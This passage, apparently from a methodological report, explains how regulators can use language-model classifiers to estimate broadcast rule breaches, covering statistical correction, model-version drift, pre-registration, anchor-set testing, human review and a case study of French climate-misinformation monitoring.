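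Egami and colleagues tested this correction on existing social science datasets, using 100 expert labels for each and an older open model, flan-ul2. On a misinformation task, the model labelled 77.6 per cent of the texts correctly, but the share it flagged was off by 9 points on average. On a toxicity task, the share was off by 34.8 points. Correction removed almost all of this bias. The corrected estimates were only slightly more precise than estimates from the 100 expert labels alone, with a typical error of 4.3 points against 5.0 for misinformation and 4.9 against 5.0 for toxicity.

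### Why the sample must be random

The correction assumes that the model's errors in the sample match its errors everywhere else. Only choosing the sample at random guarantees this on average.

For example, a regulator might save effort by using 2,000 items that people had complained about. Suppose 400 of them are breaches. With the same error rates as before, the model flags 280 of these and 76 of the others, a total of 356. This is fewer than people flag, so the correction adds 2.2 points to the model's uncorrected estimate of 5.1 per cent. The result is 7.3 per cent, which is even further from the true 0.5 per cent. Rogan and Gladen's formula would still give the right estimate if the error rates were the same for complaints as for other items, but items that attract complaints are probably harder to judge.

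Checking only flagged items will always make the total too low, because the sample can never include the 150 breaches that the model missed. Egami and colleagues rule this out by requiring that every item have a known, nonzero chance of selection.

### A weak model can make the estimate worse

The estimate of 0.51 per cent is close to the truth, but its confidence interval is very wide. Angelopoulos and colleagues calculate the 95 per cent margin as:

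1.96 × √(variance of the differences / sample size + variance of the model's codes / number of items)

In the example, the margin is about 0.95 percentage points either way, so the interval runs from below zero to about 1.5 per cent. If the regulator used only the human codes, its estimate would be 10 / 2,000 = 0.5 per cent, with a margin of 0.31 points. Adding the model's 100,000 codes makes the interval about three times as wide.

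The human estimate rests on 10 breaches, and another random sample might contain 7 or 13. The combined estimate rests on the 97 items where people and the model disagreed, 94 of them false flags. Another sample could easily contain 85 or 103, and each false flag shifts the estimate by 0.05 points. The three missed breaches add noise to both estimates, so when breaches are rare, the combined estimate is more precise than the human one only if more than about half of the model's flags are right. Halterman and Keith's advice holds for a model that accurate, but in the example only 7 per cent of the flags are right.

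*PPI++* (2023) reduces the problem by giving the model's codes a weight, usually between 0 and 1:

estimate = human share in the sample + weight × (model's share of all items − model's share of the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the best weight, which is about 0.07 here. The weight is this low because only 7 per cent of flagged items are breaches and almost no unflagged ones are, so a flag raises the probability of a breach by only about 0.07. With this weight, the margin falls to 0.30 points, barely better than the 0.31 from people alone. Having the model code 100,000 items narrows the margin about as much as having people code 90 more.

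The guarantee in *PPI++* that its intervals "always improve" on those from human labels alone holds only for large samples, as Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch*, because the regulator has to estimate the weight from the same scarce human codes. For data that follow a normal distribution, the method helps only if the correlation between model and human codes exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human-coded items. This threshold is 0.02 for a sample of 2,000 and 0.24 for a sample of 20, so the correlation of 0.21 in the example is high enough for the larger sample but not the smaller one. These figures are only a rough guide for rare yes/no codes, which don't follow a normal distribution. Choosing the weight and making the estimate with the same items can also produce intervals that are too narrow. To correct this, the regulator can choose the weight on half of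 the sample, make the estimate on the other half, then swap the halves and average the results.

### Sample flagged and unflagged items separately

The model is more useful for deciding which items people should code. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) divides the items into groups, samples each group separately and combines the results, weighted by group size. If the groups are the flagged and unflagged items, this becomes ordinary stratified sampling.

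With the same budget of 2,000 human codes, the regulator could draw 500 of the 5,063 flagged items and 1,500 of the 94,937 unflagged ones. In the flagged group, people would find about 35 breaches, each standing for about 10 items. In the unflagged group, they would find two or three, each standing for about 63. The estimated total would be about 480 breaches if they found two in the unflagged group and about 540 if they found three.

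| Method, with 2,000 human codes | Margin around 0.5%, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan and Gladen's formula | ±1.45 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.95 |
| Human codes alone, random sample | ±0.31 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | ±0.30 |
| 500 flagged and 1,500 unflagged items | ±0.22 |

People would have to code about 3,900 randomly chosen items to match the margin in the last row. All these margins come from an approximation that is inaccurate for small counts, so the regulator should calculate its published interval with a method designed for rare events.

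Three quarters of the budget goes to items that are almost all acceptable because the regulator learns the breach rate among flagged items quite quickly, and most of the remaining doubt concerns the breaches that the model missed. Dobi and colleagues found a similar limit when they simulated a system that favours risky-looking content. Moderate favouring narrowed the interval by about 46 per cent, but extreme favouring made it 2.9 times wider than the moderate version, because a few low-risk items with very large weights dominated the result.

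### Comparing one outlet with another

Comparisons are riskier than totals because the model may make more mistakes on one outlet than on another. Suppose a talk station and a news station each broadcast 10,000 items. The model finds 70 per cent of breaches on both, but it often wrongly flags heated calls as breaches, so its false positive rate is 8 per cent on the talk station and 3 per cent on the news station.

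| | Talk station | News station |
|---|---|---|
| True share in breach | 1% | 2% |
| Share flagged | 8.6% | 4.3% |
| Corrected with one false positive rate for both (5.5%) | 4.8% | below zero |
| Corrected with each station's own rate | 1.0% | 2.0% |

The news station has twice as many breaches, but the model flags the talk station twice as often. Correcting both stations with the average error rates widens this false gap, because the formula divides the difference between their flag rates by recall minus the false positive rate, which is less than 1. Only correcting each station with its own error rates gives the right order.

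*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows with real data that correction can make a comparison less accurate. Two language models answered exam questions, and two other models judged whether the answers were right. On biology, the first model was 4.8 points more accurate than the second, but the raw judgments put it 11.5 to 12.7 points behind. Correcting the judgments with the same error rates for both models put it 21.8 to 33 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Tuned prediction-powered inference, using separate human codes for each model, correctly put the first model ahead but overstated its lead at 13 to 15 points.

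Fiedler recommends measuring recall and the false positive rate for each group and checking whether they differ. In biology they clearly did. In mathematics, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the judges' error rates did not clearly differ, yet the shared correction still produced a confident gap of 6 to 9 points. Fiedler therefore treats a difference as a warning, but does not take the lack of one to mean that the comparison is valid.

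These were AI models answering exam questions, not broadcasters, but earlier evidence that classifiers treat dialects, quotations and target groups differently suggests that error rates are unlikely to be equal for two stations. A regulator that wants to rank outlets needs a random human-coded sample from each, which is expensive. With 2,000 human codes per station, an estimate of the true 1-point gap in the example would have a margin of error of about 0.75 points. If the regulator can't afford that, it should publish separate estimates with their intervals and no ranking.

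The ranking can also depend on what the regulator counts. Dobi and colleagues estimate the share of views that go to violating content, so each violating post counts in proportion to its views. A platform could have more violating posts than its rival but fewer views of them. In that case, the regulator should report both figures or explain which one its duties concern.

### A corrected total does not identify the breaches

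The correction in the example reduces 5,063 flags to an estimate of about 510 breaches, but the regulator still has a list of 5,063 flagged items. About 350 of them are breaches, and the model missed another 150. If the regulator fined a broadcaster for an item chosen at random from the list, it would be wrong 93 per cent of the time.

A more accurate total does not make the labels on individual items more accurate. Prediction-powered inference corrects only the average, so it gives a sound, though imprecise, estimate even for a model that is usually wrong about individual items. Egami and colleagues list the classification of individual documents among the tasks their method does not cover. Pinterest takes no action against any post or user based on the labels behind its prevalence figures.

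## Fix the model, the prompt and the version

A correction for a model's errors holds only for the model and prompt used when those errors were measured. If a regulator changes either, the number of flags may rise or fall the next year even though broadcasters have changed nothing. Researchers call a change in what the codes mean "drift". The table lists the likely causes of drift and, for each, a test that varies only that cause.

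| What may change | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Nothing except chance in the model's output | Code the same items twice with the same set-up |
| The wording of the prompt | Code the same items with several prompts that mean the same thing |
| The model, or its version | Code the same items with both |
| A hosted model that its provider alters without notice | Code a fixed set of items every month |
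| The codebook | Code the same items under the old and new text, with the same model |
| Language and public debate | Have people code a fresh sample each year and compare the model with them |
| The human coders' standards | Slip old items into the coders' new batches |

### Repeated runs

A language model generates text by choosing among likely next words, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero the model should always choose the most likely word, but rounding in the hardware can still change the result. Camuffo and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same prompt 100 times, asking it to choose between two business plans. The probability it gave to the first plan ranged from 0.68 to 0.92, and a range this wide persisted at a temperature of zero.

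That range never crosses 0.5, so a model that always gave its likelier answer would have picked the first plan every time. An item whose probability hovers around 0.5 would get different answers on different runs, so repeating a run should mostly change the borderline codes, which are the ones broadcasters contest. Before a flag goes further, the agency can run the item ten times and record how often it gets each code.

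### The wording of the prompt

*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (Liu, 2026) tested 20 prompts that all asked a model to say whether a question calls for a number, a location, a person, a description, an entity or an abbreviation. GPT-4o mini classified about 80.8 per cent of 500 questions correctly with the best prompt and about 54.6 per cent with the worst. The best began "Examine the meaning of the question" and the worst "If someone asks the following question", and few people could have guessed which would do better. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, ranged from 39.2 to 75.6 per cent.

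On average, GPT-4o mini gave the same code under two of these prompts on 71 per cent of questions. Liu then combined the codes from groups of prompts by vote. The results from two groups of ten matched on 95 per cent of questions, though some of that rise may come from prompts that were in both groups, since there were only 20 to draw from. Most of the gain came from the first few prompts, so an agency could use five and send a person the items on which the codes differ.

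Voting makes codes more repeatable but can't remove an error that most of the prompts share. In Liu's second task, the models rated political statements on the six-point truth scale of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, and chose the exact rating only about 30 per cent of the time. A majority vote across ten prompts on such a task would usually give a wrong answer.

Some wording changes also change the question. When Camuffo and colleagues told the model to judge the two plans as an environmental activist instead of an investor, its answers moved by 69 percentage points. The test used one pair of plans, so the size of the shift means little for other tasks. But "You are a media regulator" and "You are an ordinary viewer" may well produce different findings about the same phone-in, so the agency should treat any such role as part of the definition. McLaren and colleagues found that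 telling a model it was an expert political scientist, or asking it to reason step by step, sometimes improved its codes and sometimes made them worse.

### A new version of the same model

Two versions of one company's model can disagree widely, as different companies' models did in the tests on hate speech. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had 20 models review papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and rate them from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, accepted 62 per cent of 183 papers drawn at random, where acceptance means a rating of 3 or 4. Opus 5.5, released in September, accepted 10 per cent of the same papers under the same instructions. It rejected 95 papers that Opus 4.6 had accepted and accepted none that Opus 4.6 had rejected. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Hydrogen differed about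 as much, accepting 68 and 15 per cent of 60 papers.

Chance can't explain gaps of this size. When Guo ran these four models a second time on a smaller set of up to 24 papers, between one and five papers switched between accept and reject. Clearer instructions didn't remove the gaps. Opus 4.6 accepted 92 per cent of the smaller set and Opus 5.5 accepted 12 per cent, even though both were told that the conference accepts about 30 per cent of papers and that their ratings should match that rate.

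The later version listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, against 12 for the earlier one. In a check by another model, similar shares of the listed weaknesses were supported by the papers' text (83 and 87 per cent), so the later version was not simply worse. Across the whole conference, about 24 per cent of human reviewers' first ratings were a 3 or 4, so by that standard one version was too lenient and the other too strict. Not every update changes the results this much. In six of eleven comparisons between successive versions, the update lowered the share of accepted papers by 25 points or more, while in the other five it moved the share by 12 points or less. An agency can't know how large an update's effect is until it tests the new version.

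The two Opus versions put papers in a similar order. Their rankings of 57 papers had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 between two runs of a single version on the smaller set. The versions agreed on 46 or 47 of 56 papers when Guo let each accept the top 30 per cent of its own ranking, but on only 32 when they used their ratings. A screening team that reviews the 200 highest-scoring programmes each month is therefore fairly safe when the version changes. But a ranking can't show whether breaches have become more common, because the top 30 per cent is the same share of programmes however many contain breaches.

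The software that passes requests to a model can also change the model's ratings, because it may add its own instructions. When Guo replaced the built-in instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's program for running its models, with a single line, the share that Opus 4.6 accepted fell from 82 to 57 per cent, but none of Opus 5.5's ratings changed. An agency that records only the prompt it wrote may omit part of what the model received.

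### The same name, a different model

Providers can also change a model without renaming it. Facchini (2026) describes an early example in *Auditing a Moving Target*. Chen, Zaharia and Zou put the same questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March 2023 and again in June. The models' answers on mathematics, sensitive questions and code differed greatly, and OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it updated them.

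Customers can now often request a dated version, such as the GPT-4.1 of 14 April 2025. Facchini tested whether that version stayed the same by sending it the same 5,400 requests, character for character, in September 2025 and September 2026. In each request, the model had to decide how much to invest in a start-up, and only the founder's name and university varied. The advantage for graduates of elite universities shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and an advantage of 0.30 for French names over white American ones disappeared.

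A joint test of nine such effects gave a p-value of 0.005, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. However, no single effect passed the strictest test, and the 2025 responses were stored without the model name that the provider returned. This is moderate evidence, from one model, that a dated model name does not guarantee fixed behaviour. A third set of requests, five weeks after the second, gave similar results to the second, so repeating an audit after a month may give false reassurance.

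Facchini tested four models in 2025. A year later, Google had shut down one of the other three, Mistral had retired another, and a hosting company had withdrawn the third from the service Facchini used. In October 2026 Google also began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes, and in both cases that Facchini could check, they gave less than they had promised.

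Legal disputes can last much longer than six months. GB News broadcast its hour-long programme with Rishi Sunak in February 2024, and the High Court ruled on the fine in December 2026. If a hosted model had flagged the programme, the provider might well have retired the model before the hearing, after which nobody could have rerun it to check whether it still gave the same code.

The alternative is to download an open model and store its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that a provider can't alter or withdraw it. McLaren and colleagues use only open models partly for this reason. The agency also has to keep the software and settings, since models often run in a compressed form and the degree of compression can change borderline codes.

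### Codebooks, language and people

An agency should change one thing at a time. If it adopts a new model and a reworded codebook on the same day, it cannot tell which one raised the number of flags. It can separate the two effects by coding the same items with the old model and old codebook, then the new model and old codebook, then the new model and new codebook.

Some edits are unavoidable. If Ofcom had been coding programmes when the High Court held that Jacob Rees-Mogg's programme was current affairs, it would have had to rewrite its definition of a news programme. The human codes on older items would have become out of date too. The change would have broken the series even if the model had stayed the same.

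A harmless phrase can become a coded insult within months, and a subject that no party disputed last year can be politically controversial this year. A stored model is not updated after its training ends, so it may keep applying the old meaning. Tests on old items won't reveal this, because those items predate the change. If the model still agrees with human coders on old items but agrees less on a fresh sample, the content is more likely to have changed than the model.

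Human coders drift too. Their standards may shift as they get used to extreme material or as new colleagues join. Suppose coders flagged 60 items in a batch two years ago, but flag only 45 when they recode it now without knowing they have seen it before. Their standard has loosened, and without the recoding the agency would probably have blamed the model for flagging too much.

### When somebody wants a particular result

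The choice of model and prompt leaves room for manipulation. *Large Language Model Hacking* measured how much room, using 2,361 hypotheses from 37 coding tasks. A typical hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. Testing whether one station breaks the rules more often than another involves the same kind of comparison. The study ran 18 models with at least five prompts for each task and compared the conclusions with those from human codes.

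GPT-4o with an arbitrary prompt turned a true difference into a significant difference in the opposite direction about 4 per cent of the time. Somebody who tried every combination of model and prompt and kept one could have produced a wrong result far more often. At least one combination reversed the true difference in 68.3 per cent of cases, hid it in 98.1 per cent, and produced a significant difference in 94.4 per cent of the cases where none existed. Some of the 18 models were very small, and a critic might reject a study that used them. But even with only the seven best models, an analyst could have hidden a true difference in 68.1 per cent of cases and produced a significant difference in 69.7 per cent of the cases where none existed.

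These models date from 2024 and 2025. Better ones should leave an analyst less room, although Guo's results show that recent versions can still differ enormously. The study also removed texts on which human coders disagreed. Coders would disagree on many texts about impartiality, which would probably give an analyst more room.

People can manipulate human coding too, by choosing sympathetic coders or slanting their instructions, but this takes weeks and money, and the coders may talk about it. Rewriting a prompt takes a minute, and nobody else needs to know about the old one. Many of the people who run these exercises want a particular answer. A campaign group wants to show that a broadcaster is biased, the broadcaster wants to show that it isn't, and a regulator that critics call weak may want to find breaches. Any of them can get the answer they want without meaning to cheat. An analyst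 who is sure that a station is biased will look for faults in a prompt that clears it, reword the prompt, and stop when the result looks sensible.

### Write the choices down before seeing the data

The usual defence is to specify the whole exercise in advance, in a dated document that its authors can't change later. The document should contain:

- the codebook and the full text of every prompt;
- the model, its version and its settings, including any instructions that other software adds;
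- how the agency will draw the sample and combine repeated codes;
- the comparison it will make and the result that would count as a finding.

Guo did something similar with predictions about the conference's decisions, due on 16 December 2026. Guo fixed the plans and scoring program before anyone could know the decisions, and recorded each file's fingerprint in the Bitcoin blockchain, where nobody can backdate it. A regulator could instead deposit its document with a court or an auditor.

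Specifying the model and prompt in advance doesn't stop somebody from first trying 50 prompts on last month's programmes and then registering the one that catches the station they want to catch. Two further rules make this harder. Following McLaren and colleagues, the agency should develop its prompt on one set of human-coded items and test it on a separate set. *Large Language Model Hacking* recommends that researchers also report every combination they tried. An agency could register three models and five prompts and publish all 15 results. If the talk station comes out ahead in 14, the choice of model and prompt hardly matters, but if it does so in only eight, the agency has no finding.

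An outsider can partly check whether the list is complete. For three of the four models in the 2025 tests, Facchini compared the amount of text in the study's records with the providers' bills, and they matched within a few per cent. The comparison was impossible for GPT-4.1 because OpenAI's usage history no longer went back far enough. An auditor could make the same comparison for an agency while the bills still exist, since a bill for 40 runs would be hard to reconcile with a report of 15.

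Registering a prompt shows only that the agency didn't choose it because of its result on these data. The prompt can still be a bad one. If it equates impartiality with equal airtime, for example, an agency can follow it faithfully and get the wrong result.

### Test the new version on an anchor set

The agency will eventually have to change models. Every new version must code the same anchor set, a fixed collection of items that humans have already coded. For example, a regulator replacing version A with version B might have version B code 500 anchor items drawn at random from its broadcasts.

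| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| A does not flag | 30 | 420 | 450 |
| Total | 70 | 430 | 500 |

Version B flags 70 items instead of 50. If the regulator simply switched versions, it would report 40 per cent more breaches even if the broadcasts were the same.

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, shows whether chance could explain the increase. It ignores the 460 items that both versions coded alike. If the versions differed only by chance, the other 40 should split about evenly between new flags and dropped ones. They split 30 to 10, and the statistic is:

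(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10

An imbalance this large would occur by chance about twice in 1,000 times (p is about 0.002).

Unlike the test, the human codes can show which version is better. If people coded 24 of the 30 newly flagged items as breaches, version B caught 24 breaches that A missed. If they coded only 6 as breaches, B added 24 false flags. Switching to B breaks the series of reported figures either way, but the regulator should consider staying with A only in the second case.

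Multiplying the old figures by 1.4 would not repair the series, because the ratio between the two versions' counts depends on the content. Version B dropped a fifth of A's flags and flagged 6.7 per cent of the items that A had cleared. At a talk station where A flagged 200 of 500 items, the same rates would mean 40 dropped flags and 20 new ones. B would therefore flag 180, and the station would appear to improve after the switch even though the average station would appear to get worse.

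Totals can also hide changes in individual items. If B had added 30 flags and dropped 30, both versions would flag 50 items and McNemar's statistic would be zero. *RADE* (2026), a framework for testing systems built on language models, suggests reporting the share of items on which two versions give different outcomes, which would be 12 per cent here. It treats these as items to inspect rather than failures, since some of the changes may be improvements. An agency that makes individual findings needs to inspect them even when its totals don't change.

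The anchor items should stay secret, because models can recognise published material. Given only titles, Opus 5.5 named the correct first author for all 27 past conference papers on which it offered a name. Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 past papers that it said it recognised, while Guo's estimate from similar papers was about five. This recognition is another reason not to use published rulings as the reference.

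### Decide when a change breaks the series

Camuffo and colleagues advise researchers to code the anchor items again whenever the provider, version or settings change, and at regular intervals in between. If reliability falls "materially", they should pause or go back to the old version. An agency needs to replace "materially" with a numerical threshold, and set it before seeing how the new version performs.

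A p-value isn't enough for this. Suppose version B had added 17 flags and dropped 10, for a total of 57. McNemar's statistic would be 1.8, which is not statistically significant. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change would run from a fall of 0.6 percentage points to a rise of 3.4. Since A flags 10 per cent of items, the regulator could not rule out a rise of about a third in its reported breaches. A better rule is to continue the series only if the whole interval lies within a stated limit, such as a tenth of the old total. Even if the versions differ on only 4 per cent of items, split evenly between added and dropped flags, meeting that limit takes about 1,540 anchor items.

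The changeover could then go as follows.

1. Run version A over the anchor items twice, to see how many codes change by chance.
2. Run version B over them with the same prompt and codebook, and have people look at every item whose code changes.
3. Run both versions side by side on new broadcasts for a few months, because the anchor items may no longer resemble what stations put out.
4. Apply the written rule. If the series breaks, recode the earlier years with version B, which requires stored transcripts, or start a new series and publish both versions' figures for the months in which they overlapped.

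If version A becomes unavailable before step 3, the regulator can compare only against the codes version A already gave the anchor items. This is a reason to store those codes and to begin before the provider's notice period ends.

A regulator can change model versions and keep its corrected totals comparable if it has people code a fresh random sample each year and corrects that year's total from the sample. Each correction removes the errors of the version in use that year, though a less accurate version will widen the margin of error. Comparing years then depends on the human coders applying the same standard, so the old items in their batches matter more than the model's anchor set.

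## Have people review what the model flags

Fixing the model version makes a regulator's yearly figures easier to compare, but the model will still flag many programmes that broke no rule. The usual remedy is to have a person review each flagged programme before the regulator acts against the broadcaster. American officials did not have people do this kind of review when they used ChatGPT on humanities grants.

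In the 1,000-item example, the model flagged 80 items, and the human coders had judged 35 of them to be breaches. If reviewers examine the 80 as carefully as those coders did, they will confirm 35 and clear 45. Precision rises from 44 to 100 per cent, because every item left on the list is a breach by the coders' standard. Recall stays at 70 per cent, because the other 15 breaches are among the 920 items that the reviewers don't see.

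Review also can't make scrutiny equal across stations. Suppose a talk station and a news station each broadcast 100 breaches. The model finds 80 on the talk station, where presenters are blunt, and 40 on the news station, where people make the same claims in measured language. Reviewers confirm all 120, and the talk station looks twice as bad. If the regulator responds by checking all of the talk station's output and only a quarter of the news station's, the next counts will be 80 and 10. The talk station will then look eight times as bad, even though every finding is correct and both stations still broadcast 100 breaches.

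### How the French monitoring works

The best-documented system of this kind in broadcasting looks for climate misinformation on French television and radio. Three organisations run it: Science Feedback, which checks facts; Data for Good, a network of volunteer data specialists; and QuotaClimat, which campaigns for more and better coverage of the environment. They monitor news programmes, as defined by the French broadcasting regulator Arcom, on ten television channels and eight radio stations.

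Software transcribes the programmes and divides them into two-minute segments. A keyword search picks out the segments that mention the climate, and a model marks the ones that may contain misinformation. Fact-checkers then decide each case, identify the speaker and record their sources. Data For Good, QuotaClimat and Science Feedback's *Cartographie de la désinformation climatique dans les médias français et brésiliens* (2025) gives the monthly workload. The last row is an average over the 529 cases confirmed between January and August 2025.

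| Stage | Segments or cases a month |
|---|---|
| Monitored | 115,000 to 125,000 segments |
| Mention the climate and go to the model | 20,000 to 25,000 segments |
| Flagged by the model | About 400 segments |
| Confirmed by fact-checkers | About 66 cases |

The channels broadcast about 4,000 hours of news a month, of which the model flags about 13, though looking up the sources takes much longer than listening. Because the first transcripts are poor, the groups transcribe the flagged segments again with a better program before anyone reads them. This helps the fact-checkers, but the model works from the first transcripts, so a garbled sentence that it does not flag is never transcribed again.

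Science Feedback (2025, English edition) counts a statement as misinformation if it is clearly false, or if it is misleading and likely to deceive the public about established facts. In one example, a guest compares carbon dioxide to a black curtain over a window, saying that more curtains change nothing because the first already blocks the light. The fact-checkers exclude reported speech, such as a journalist quoting a politician, and statements that someone contradicts within the segment.

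The model is the July 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which the groups trained further on 150 television transcripts. Its stated recall is about 80 per cent and its precision 40 per cent, so fact-checkers can expect to reject about six flags in ten. The groups favoured recall because a person checks every flag. Precision is lower for false claims about air conditioning than for denials that the climate is changing.

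These figures don't fit the workload. At 400 flags a month, eight months would give 3,200, and 40 per cent of those is 1,280 cases, not 529. If 3,200 is right, the fact-checkers confirmed only 17 per cent. Perhaps 400 describes a busy month, or several neighbouring segments were counted as one case. The groups may also have measured precision on a sample with more misinformation than ordinary broadcasts contain, which would make precision look higher. The recall figure is even harder to assess, because the method section defines recall but doesn't describe the sample used to measure it.

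The evidence that the fact-checkers agree with one another is also weaker than it looks. A second annotator recoded 200 segments drawn at random from those the first had confirmed, and the report gives a kappa of 0.9. But kappa can't rise above zero when one coder gives every item the same label, as the first annotator apparently did. The 0.9 must come from a different sample or calculation, perhaps the percentage of segments on which the two agreed. A sample of confirmed cases also can't show whether the fact-checkers rejected flags they should have confirmed.

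### What the counts can show

Euronews (2025) reported that the first results, for January to March 2025, listed 128 cases, 40 of them on Sud Radio, a private talk station. Science Feedback's *2025 review of climate misinformation and environmental coverage in the French media* gives 665 for the whole year. The monthly average fell by about half after August, which the review attributes largely to the lack of a major debate on environmental policy. Torrente (2026), in *La désinformation climatique atteint une ampleur inédite dans les médias français*, reports 452 cases for the first half of 2026, 28 per cent more than a year earlier. Sud Radio, the news channel CNews, Europe 1 and RMC had the most.

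Since fact-checkers confirmed every case, false flags can't explain the rise, but a change in the share of cases the model misses could. If a retrained model's recall went from 70 to 90 per cent while broadcasts stayed the same, the number of confirmed cases would rise by 29 per cent. Nothing suggests that this happened, and Science Feedback's *Premier semestre 2026* offers a more ordinary explanation, which is that the channels talked about the environment more than in the two previous years. But the groups expect to retrain the model as new false claims appear, and each new version would need testing on an anchor set.

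Uneven recall could also explain part of the differences between channels. In the first eight months of 2025, Sud Radio broadcast one case for every 40 minutes of climate news, and CNews broadcast one an hour. These gaps are probably too large for uneven recall to explain entirely, but the model was trained on television transcripts, and nobody has published its recall for each station.

### What reached the regulator

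By October 2025, Arcom had warned or sanctioned three outlets over climate coverage, and Science Feedback calls the contrast with the number of cases striking. None of the three decisions seems to come from the tool. Arcom fined CNews €20,000 in July 2024 because a guest had called climate change a conspiracy in 2023, and it warned Sud Radio that summer. The broadcasts behind both decisions predate the period that the counts cover. In 2025, Arcom reminded Radio Classique of its obligations after a guest denied, unchallenged, that people cause global warming, but that station is not one of the 18 monitored. As of October 2025, Arcom had dismissed QuotaClimat's other complaints or was still considering them.

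The record in 2026 is mixed. Arcom refused to give CNews formal notice, a binding order to comply, over climate-sceptic remarks that nobody on air had contradicted. *Conseil d’Etat : QuotaClimat dépose un recours pour « désinformation climatique » sur CNews* (Satellifacts, 2026) reports that QuotaClimat appealed to France's highest administrative court on 1 July. QuotaClimat's announcement, *L'Arcom donne raison à une saisine de QuotaClimat sur SudRadio* (Torrente, 2026), reports that Arcom upheld a complaint against Sud Radio in October. A member of parliament had made claims about low-emission zones on 7 April without challenge, and Arcom found a failure of rigour and honesty. The tool monitors Sud Radio and may have found the segment, but a listener could also have reported it.

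The clearest link between the monitoring and a request for enforcement dates from 5 October 2026, when Caraty, Sauvignon and Tallent (2026), in *Invisibiliser, polariser, désinformer*, cited an abnormally high number of misinformation cases on CNews in July 2025 and asked Arcom to give the channel formal notice. They also found that nobody on CNews spoke against the Duplomb law, a disputed farming law, that month. Fabre (2026), in *Pluralisme et rigueur de l’information*, reports that the material consisted of 75 hours of environmental segments from four news channels.

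Comparing four channels over the same month is a much better basis for a complaint than a list of flagged clips, because it includes what the rivals broadcast. But it covers only one month, in a summer when cases ran at about three times the rate of early 2025. Arcom does not appear to have ruled on the complaint by early December. It served CNews a formal notice on plurality of opinion in June 2026, but that was a separate matter and came before the complaint.

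It isn't surprising that hundreds of cases have led to so few decisions. A fact-checker asks whether a statement is false and goes uncontradicted for two minutes, while Arcom asks whether the broadcaster failed in its duties. If a presenter corrects a guest in the third minute, the segment can count as a case even though the broadcaster did its job.

### What the critics dispute

The groups send each channel its cases before publishing them, so the channel can object. CNews disputed the October study, and Torrente (2026) published QuotaClimat's answer in *Manquements au pluralisme sur CNews* three days after the complaint. Critics had questioned the monitoring itself at a National Assembly hearing in March, recorded in *Compte rendu n° 54* (Assemblée nationale, 2026).

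Géraldine Woessner, an editor at the magazine *Le Point*, said that the groups counted true statements as false. Her example was the claim that public support for renewable energy will cost tens of billions of euros, which the national audit office has estimated at 84 billion. Eva Morel of QuotaClimat replied that people were confusing cases with narratives. A case is a particular statement that a fact-checker has examined, and a narrative is a general message, not necessarily false, under which the groups file similar cases. This is a good answer if the statements in the cases are false, which anyone can check because the groups publish them.

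The climate scientist François-Marie Bréon made the more damaging point that scientists agree completely on the physics of global warming but not on the remedies, which are partly a political choice. More than 90 per cent of the cases that belong to a narrative concern remedies, mostly renewable energy. Jean Sauvignon of QuotaClimat answered that the definition allows criticism of a remedy and covers only unsupported claims of fact. Reviewers still have to decide where criticism ends and a false claim begins, and a second reviewer using the same definition will tend to draw the line in the same place. Publishing separate totals for physics and remedies would let readers who accept only the physics total use it alone.

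Politicians at the hearing also complained that the system leaves out *Sur le front*, an environmental series on public television that they considered activist. The series falls outside the monitoring because Arcom doesn't class it as news, and Sauvignon said that the groups follow Arcom's category. The rule is neutral on its face, but reviewing the flags, however carefully, can't show what an excluded programme said.

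Sauvignon stressed that AI only narrows the search and that Science Feedback verifies every case by hand. The people who confirm cases are therefore separate from the campaigners who file complaints, although their organisations are partners. A regulator that receives a complaint should have its own staff judge the broadcast independently.

### Reviewers drift towards the label they see

A model can also influence its reviewers too much. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how much a model's suggestions change people's decisions. In the study, 410 online workers coded extracts from community conversations. The main set was 200 extracts from New York about the pandemic and vaccination, with 20 possible labels such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people coded each extract.

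One group saw only the extract. Others also saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form. A label counted as the group's answer if at least three of the five people chose it.

| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81 to 87% |
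| GPT-4's labels that all five people also chose | 8% | 28 to 38% |
| GPT-4's F1, with the people's labels as the reference | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Extracts labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

The last two rows are for the plain list. GPT-4 gave the same answers throughout, so its F1 rose only because people's answers had moved closer to its own. The F1 of Llama 3.1, an open model, rose about as much, from 0.44 to 0.79, when people saw its suggestions. Anyone who saw only the higher scores would have concluded that both models coded well.

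The shift doesn't prove that people became less accurate. They had 20 labels to remember, and GPT-4 may have reminded them of some they had overlooked. The researchers had no correct answers to compare with. But the five coders' agreement no longer meant that they had reached the same view independently. Paid online workers may also follow suggestions more readily than specialists who know the rules. Schroeder and colleagues leave that possibility for others to test.

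Suggestions didn't save time. People took 54 seconds per extract without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4, though the slower groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. In the New York experiments, people felt more confident with suggestions. Telling them the suggestions came from AI made little difference, so a warning label on the reviewer's screen is unlikely to solve the problem.

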